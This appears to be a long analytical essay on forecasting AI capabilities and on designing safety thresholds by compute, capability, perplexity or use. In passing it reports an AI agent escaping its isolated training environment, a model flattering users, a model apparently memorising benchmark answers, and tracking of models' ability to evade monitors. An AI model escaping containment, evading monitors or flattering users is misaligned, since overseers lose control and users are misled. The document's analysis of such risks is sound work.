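Extending a straight line in early 2024 would have given the wrong forecast for 2025, because a new training method changed the slope. The current slope is also uncertain, because several steepening curves fitted the data nearly as well as the two straight lines. The curves and lines give similar predictions for the next few months but very different ones for the next few years.

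*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a slower estimate of progress over the same period. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring models to a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The doubling time did fall to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024 and 210 before that, but there was no very large jump. Kwa and colleagues had estimated 143 days for 2024, so estimates of the pace in a single year can differ by about a quarter even after the year has ended.

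AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the difference. Outsiders can't check this estimate well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is roughly right, forecasts based on past trends will tend to underestimate progress for as long as AI's effect on the speed of research keeps growing.

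### How far ahead of the trend was Claude Mythos Preview?

The most discussed possible jump in ability of 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. In June, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

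A month earlier, Point Estimate had pooled the available cyber tests and found Mythos Preview only about three weeks ahead of the trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. On general ability, the model was one or two months ahead. GPT-5.5 seemed as good at hacking and slightly further ahead of the trend.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the data available to each analysis. Anthropic had two versions of the model, and some early results came from the weaker one, which was close to GPT-5.5. Good models were also already scoring near the maximum on several early benchmarks, which made it hard to measure how much better one model was than another. On CyberGym, for example, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. By June, Epoch AI could add two harder benchmarks. It also reports that the stronger version completed Cooling Tower, another simulated attack, in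 three of ten attempts, which no other model had managed. The larger estimate is therefore probably closer to the truth, though its wide interval is also consistent with a modest jump.

The advance was also clear in only one part of hacking. Epoch AI found a clear leap in exploiting known flaws. Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control of a program, which earlier models could rarely do. The evidence for a leap in finding flaws was unclear, because earlier models had already been good at it and organisations were spending far more on the search at the same time.

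A faulty test can make a model's abilities appear to jump. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, which put it ten months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had already found that at least 16% of the problems were faulty, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. Point Estimate notes that the model must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, which suggests that it remembered some answers.

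Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws arrived earlier than the trend predicted, but it wasn't a new kind of ability. Models had been getting better at this for years and would have reached the same level around the end of 2026. The early arrival still left defenders with less time to prepare, since a company that had planned to finish its new safeguards by November needed them in April.

### A trend that is getting harder to measure

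By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check.

Horizons had become harder to measure because METR was running out of long tasks. The 12-hour horizon that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in March had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra guessed then that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

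If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it should have been about 70 hours by November. Starting from 5.3 hours gives about 30, much closer to the 27 that METR reported. So the February estimate was probably too high, or the new tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests. Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours, which had looked far too low in March, now looks fairly accurate, though we can't tell exactly how accurate because METR changed the tasks in between.

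Part of the trend's shape may come from the unit of measurement, as with the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues explained. Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so a steadily improving model's horizon would appear to jump through that range. ErnestScribbler points out that if METR's most skilled people did the hardest tasks, their times would make those tasks look too short and growth too slow. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

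The trend also leaves out work that is hard to grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tests of such work. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on such tasks too, but the 3.6-month doubling time doesn't apply to them.

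Ordinary work may differ even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies measured different tasks in different ways, so these ratios are rough. But a gap that large means a forecaster could predict the benchmark correctly and still be wrong by years about when AI will do ordinary work.

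### How far ahead forecasts reach

Broad averages are easier to forecast than single skills because individual surprises partly cancel out. Suppose an index averages 15 benchmarks, and each is typically six months ahead of or behind its own trend. If these deviations are independent, the index will typically be off by only about a month and a half. But if a new training method moves many benchmarks together, giving any two deviations a correlation of 0.25, the typical error rises to 3.3 months. Adding more benchmarks can't reduce it below three months, because averaging doesn't cancel the deviations they share.

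Uncertainty about the pace matters much more over longer periods. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, a doubling time of seven months gives 49 hours after six months, and one of 3.6 months gives 86. A developer would make fairly similar plans for either. After two years, the same two rates give about 290 hours and about 2,700, which would call for very different plans.

Forecasters can roughly predict how capable models will be on average over the next several months, at least on tasks with checkable answers. They can't reliably predict the month a particular skill will arrive, and they have been poor at predicting when the pace of progress will change. A developer can partly compensate for this by testing often. At the current doubling time, if a company tested its models only every six months, their time horizon would more than triple between tests.

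## Whether evidence against surprise weakens these threat models

Some people have taken evidence that AI abilities don't appear without warning as a reason to think AI won't cause a catastrophe. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) drew a similar conclusion from their finding that most reported emergent abilities come from in-context learning, writing on the study's web page that people can deploy language models "without concerns regarding latent hazardous abilities and the prospect of an existential threat". The University of Bath's press release about the study, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), describes the models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* extended the conclusion from language models to AI in general.

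Lu and colleagues call misinformation a significant danger, and Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author at Bath, also names fraud. Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who led the research, said in the release that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". But the researchers treat these dangers as misuse that falls short of an existential threat, and Tayyar Madabushi thinks it would be premature to regulate AI because of perceived existential threats.

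### The missing premise

The argument needs two premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Language models have no hidden abilities that could appear without warning.
2. AI could cause an existential catastrophe only through such an ability.

Lu and colleagues' experiments support the first premise, at least for the models they tested. Lu and colleagues never state the second premise or give evidence for it. They come closest when they write that the models' apparent potential to master new skills is what has made people worry about an existential threat. That is a claim about why people worry, and it was partly true in 2023, when emergent abilities featured in calls for a pause in AI development. But Christiano's 2019 essay and Karnofsky's population argument don't depend on hidden abilities, and neither does a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm from an automated warning system. The second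 premise is true only if all such routes to catastrophe fail for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of them do, because societies can absorb the harm, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

The phrase "controllable, predictable and safe" also conflates three different properties. A model that does exactly what its user asks is controllable, which makes it useful to swindlers, and a model with a known failure rate is predictable but still fails. Companies now build agents that work for hours after a single prompt, which weakens another possible defense of the inference, that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it.

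### Dividing the risk

Let S be the chance of a catastrophe that needs an ability nobody has measured or predicted, and E the chance of one that doesn't. If we count only the first catastrophe to happen, the total risk is

S + E.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the surprise risk is 6% and the expected-capability risk is 4%. Good evidence that abilities arrive smoothly might cut the surprise risk to 2%, or even eliminate it.

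| | Surprise risk | Expected-capability risk | Total | Expected-capability share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 6% | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Surprise risk cut by two-thirds | 2% | 4% | 6% | 67% |
| Surprise risk eliminated | 0% | 4% | 4% | 100% |

If the evidence cuts surprise risk by two-thirds, from 6% to 2%, the total falls from 10% to 6%. Anyone who accepts the evidence should therefore worry less about AI overall, but has no reason to worry less about expected-capability threat models, whose risk is still 4%. A programme that would cut that 4% by a quarter, perhaps by keeping hospitals able to run without AI, would lower the total by one percentage point with or without the evidence.

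E might even rise a little, because a society that escapes one catastrophe remains exposed to others, though with these numbers this adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Smooth progress also makes it safer to extrapolate trends. Suppose one of E's four percentage points comes from threat models that rely on a trend with a 50% chance of holding. If the evidence raises that chance to 75%, that point becomes 1.5 and E rises to 4.5%.

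How reassuring the evidence is therefore depends on a person's initial estimates of the two risks. Someone who began with a surprise risk of 9.9% and an expected-capability risk of 0.1% would conclude that ruling out surprise removes nearly all the danger. That would be reasonable only if they had good grounds for the 0.1%. Inferring "no existential threat" from "no hidden abilities" assumes, without examination, that the expected-capability risk is zero. Nobody has measured how the real risk divides between the two, and I know of no way to do so that wouldn't rest mostly on judgement.

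### How people respond to a reassuring forecast

Evidence about surprise could also change E indirectly, because predictable progress gives people time to prepare. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that when abilities grow predictably with scale, regulators can anticipate new ones and governments can prepare for them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes a model very useful for fraud. Early incidents might lead banks to invest more in detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the damage gets very large.

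The benefit depends on how accurate the forecast is. If a bank needs nine months to upgrade its fraud detection and expects a dangerous ability in a year, it can finish with three months to spare. If the ability arrives seven months early, as Epoch AI estimates for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, the bank is exposed for four months. The assumptions behind a forecast can also go out of date. Caputo found that the laws various governments were preparing in 2025 largely assumed that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead.

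Forecasts of AI's abilities also give little warning of some other dangers. A bank might know the month when AI will be able to imitate a customer's voice, and still not know that its fraud detector has the same flaw as every other bank's.

Reassurance could make things worse if it leads people to give AI more important jobs with fewer precautions. Tayyar Madabushi complains that talk of an existential threat "prevents the widespread adoption and development of these technologies". If fear is holding adoption back, removing it will speed adoption up. In the example, evidence that cut the surprise risk from 6% to 2% would leave the total at 10% if people responded by delegating enough extra work to AI to double E from 4% to 8%.

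Economists have studied a similar effect in road safety. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect, so the safer cars still saved lives. Nobody seems to have measured anything comparable for AI. Wider adoption would also include uses that reduce risk, such as searching hospital software for flaws. Tayyar Madabushi thinks the fear diverts attention from more genuine problems. In their release, the Bath researchers also warn users that relying on language models for complex reasoning without explicit instructions would probably be a mistake.

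### When an ability is missing

Lu and colleagues also claimed that language models can't reason or plan unless a prompt shows them how. This claim matters more to expected-capability threat models than any finding about how smoothly abilities arrive. If AI lacks an ability, every route that needs it is blocked, whether or not its arrival would have surprised anyone. Suppose someone thinks AI is 80% likely to have a necessary ability by 2028, and new evidence lowers this to 20%. If the other steps are as likely as before, the whole route becomes a quarter as likely.

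An inability to plan would weaken some threat models much more than others. AI officials that couldn't plan would be little use in a coup, and copies of an AI that couldn't plan would not coordinate a revolt. But an AI can misplace a decimal point in a prescription without planning to, and a thousand copies can make that mistake on the same morning.

Tayyar Madabushi has since helped develop the claim about reasoning in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025). The paper uses a scale from education research that starts with remembering, then understanding, then applying knowledge to a new problem. It argues that language models reach understanding but not application. In one study it cites, the best models scored 0.4 on a test of recognising social blunders, such as telling a host who has baked an apple pie that you dislike apple pie, while children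 aged nine to eleven averaged 0.82. In another, models did worse at arithmetic in base nine than in base ten, although they still beat chance.

The models that scored 0.4 were versions of Flan-T5, which is now very old. More importantly, Bonial and colleagues don't extend their argument to agents or to models that use tools, because feedback and explicit computation can change what such systems can do. The spies who used Claude, the models that took over Zero Energy and the program that broke into the Medicare portal all used or acted as agents. So even if the argument is right about models that only read and write text, it does little to weaken the routes that involve hacking.

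A missing ability can also make some catastrophes more likely. A model that handles familiar cases well and unfamiliar ones badly would be poor at plotting a coup, but also at running a power grid. Its tests would probably cover mostly ordinary days, and it would fail in a storm unlike anything in its training. Evidence that models can't apply their knowledge to unfamiliar cases should therefore lower our estimate of the danger from coups and raise our estimate of the danger from accidents, assuming people put models in charge of the grid anyway.

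Evidence that an ability is missing also goes out of date, whereas evidence that a model has an ability still holds for that model and usually for its successors. Lu and colleagues expected their findings to hold for GPT-4, although they couldn't test its base version, and thought that making models larger was unlikely to produce reasoning by itself. They may have been right about size, but developers also changed the training. The laboratory trial with novices is going out of date in the same way.

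### Does surprise come back in another form?

A critic could say that these threat models depend on surprise after all. Researchers didn't expect emergent misalignment, and few people would have guessed that warning 50 agents about a crowded road would lead nearly all of them to take it. If the danger is always something nobody foresaw, a long record of AI developing as predicted should be reassuring about these threat models too.

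But the record covers predictions of models' capabilities. OpenAI's successful forecasts for GPT-4 could not show whether a later update would make GPT-4o flatter its users, and that result surprised the company. To be reassured about propensities, or how models tend to behave, we would need a record of predicting them. There are early signs that this is possible, such as Li, Dai and colleagues' finding that the prompts closest to the bad training data tend to get the worst answers, but there is nothing yet that resembles a scaling law.

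Many of the failures aren't surprising in any case. A company that knows its product's failure rate can roughly predict how many failures will happen tomorrow, though not which users will see them. After the CrowdStrike outage, an airline that depends on one supplier can't be very surprised when that supplier fails.

The critic has a point about groups, since a threat model can assume a team skill that nobody has tested. Some threat models are also lazy, in that their decisive step is just that something unexpected goes wrong, which nobody can test. A threat model has to specify a mechanism, such as a shared supplier or common training data, and give some reason to think it could do enough damage. The argument about shared suppliers meets this standard fairly well. Stix and colleagues' claim that some malfunction will eventually trigger a loss of control meets it less well, because they can't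 say which malfunctions would be enough.

### If sudden jumps are common

Suppose instead that researchers showed that abilities often jump without warning. The surprise risk in the example might rise from 6% to 9%. The total would then rise to 13%, and the share that needs no new ability would fall from 40% to 31%, but the expected-capability risk would stay at about 4%. Threat models that rely on a trend would become less certain, since the ability they need might arrive years before or after the date projected from the trend.

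Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more surprises. In November 2026 he predicted "further transformative capabilities" from models that get better at predicting text, and added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI can measure its next model's loss very precisely without knowing what the model will be able to do.

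Delegating more to AI raises the risk from unforeseen abilities as well as the risk from expected ones, because an unforeseen ability is much more dangerous in a model that already runs in a thousand hospitals than in one that can't reach anything outside its laboratory. Limiting access reduces both risks. An operator therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute about emergence before deciding whether to give an AI control of infusion pumps.

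### Rules that react only to the model

Many safety rules for advanced AI take effect when a model reaches a certain level of capability or when its training uses a certain amount of computation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk", but a useful early filter because it is easy to measure. They consider capability a better guide. Ideally, they would use risk thresholds, which state directly how much harm is acceptable and with what probability, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions.

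Compute is becoming a less reliable guide even to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that different training methods produce different amounts of capability from the same computation, and that reasoning training has made this much more important. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶, such as California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would miss them. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵.

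Suppose a model is below every threshold when its developer releases it. Over the next year, its users increase from a million to a billion. Most of a country's hospitals adopt it, at first to suggest doses and later to set them. The danger is now far greater, but the developer has used no more computation to train the model, and it would get the same test scores.

| What triggers the rule | More users | Shared failures | Wider permissions |
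|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No reaction | No reaction | No reaction |
| Tests of capability | No reaction | No reaction | Reacts only if someone repeats the tests with the new access |
| Number of business users | Reacts | No reaction | No reaction |
| Estimated total risk | Reacts if the estimate includes it | Reacts if the estimate includes it | Reacts if the estimate includes it |

Company frameworks mostly rely on capability tests. Karnofsky describes them as if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delay the model if necessary. In 2024 the criterion in Google's framework was whether a model could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. OpenAI's criteria included whether a model could help an expert create a new one. The approach hasn't changed much since then.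 OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating, which the AI Security Institute discussed in December 2026, depends on what a model can do to a hardened target, not on how many people can use it.

These frameworks can address threat models that involve only expected capabilities. They suit the argument about cheap attack skills quite well, because a model that can do a hacker's work will show this in tests. But their coverage depends on their wording. Anthropic's early policy classed a model as dangerous if it substantially increased catastrophic risk by "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack", so it covered old attacks that had become cheaper. Meta's framework, as graded in 2025, used a different criterion, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A company could read that narrowly and approve a model that does only what a human expert can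 do, even if it does so for $168.

Karnofsky also considers scale when choosing tripwires, the abilities that should trigger protections. He asks what risks would follow if an AI with a human expert's abilities "could be copied, run at scale, and deployed to many users". This is a sensible precaution, since a company that assumes the widest possible use at the start doesn't need to count users later. But it covers only the tripwires he sketches, which concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and AI research. Approving doses and payments would not trigger protections, even if many hospitals and banks gave those jobs to the same model.

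European rules go further. Under the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, using criteria that include reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a developer makes a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Under the Code of Practice, companies define tiers of risk by capability and can add propensities and other measures. The Code also covers affordances, so a company that follows it conscientiously should notice if its model gets much wider access, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgement. It also treats models individually, so it is poorly suited to a fault shared by five companies' models.

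### Limiting ability by perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit on the models themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and use it to set shared safety standards. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the correct token at each of N places in a text, its loss is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ), with n = N,

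and its perplexity is eᴸ. If OpenAI's published figures use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41%. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

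Perplexity is harder to compare across companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −1,200. The model that splits the passage into 1,333 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,714 has a loss of 0.70, which would put it at the edge of the range where Pachocki expects transformative new abilities. OpenAI staff replied that it would be easy to correct for this.

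In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the more serious problem that loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning developers do after pretraining. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
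|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In that case, a rule meant to slow capability growth could lead to models with worse propensities.

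The limit might even cause the sudden jumps it is meant to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while they waited. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit was lifted or if it broke the limit. They also show that perplexity is easy to manipulate, since a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They support the proposal anyway, because it would provide more time and others could improve it.

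Pachocki and Kaplan mostly disagree about how to measure a model's ability. A model's loss and its capability score would both stay the same if another billion people started using it tomorrow. This isn't a fair criticism of Pachocki's proposed limit as a response to surprise, since Pachocki justifies it by the way "new surprising capabilities emerge". The limit would also help with threat models that rely on a trend, by delaying the date when the trend reaches the ability they need. For threat models that need only today's abilities, it would help indirectly by giving institutions more time to adapt, but every existing model could still spread.

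### Rules that react to use

Some of the alternatives depend on what people use AI for. Kaplan suggests tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, along with the capability of finished models and their ability to evade monitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. These figures would change if the company delegated more work to the same model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance.

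Faisal describes one such restriction, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Companies would wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. The wait would limit the model's use without reducing its capability. OpenAI's most drastic step in 2026 didn't depend on a capability threshold either. Constantin reports that in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was training.

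Other industries set risk thresholds that could serve as a model for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Copying this rule directly would be a mistake, because it limits only the rate of failures. An AI product limited to one catastrophic failure per billion requests could still cause a catastrophe about once a day if it handled a billion requests a day. A threshold for AI would have to limit total expected harm, so that the permitted failure rate fell as use grew.

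A regulator could do something similar without estimating the total risk, by requiring new evidence each time a product's use grows tenfold. Three million clean trials rule out failure rates above one in a million. There could still be up to one failure a day at a million requests a day, and up to ten at ten million. To keep the same assurance, a company would have to run 30 million trials or show that people would catch the extra failures. The rule could also apply when a customer lets an AI take actions it previously only recommended.

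This would be expensive, and the expense would fall most heavily on popular products, which aren't always the most dangerous. One military customer can matter more than a hundred million people using a model for homework. Nobody can reliably count an open model's users. Developers also often can't see what their customers have connected their models to, so much of the work would fall to the existing regulators of hospitals, banks and power companies. These regulators know which decisions are dangerous in their own industries, but most would first have to find out which institutions depend on the same model.
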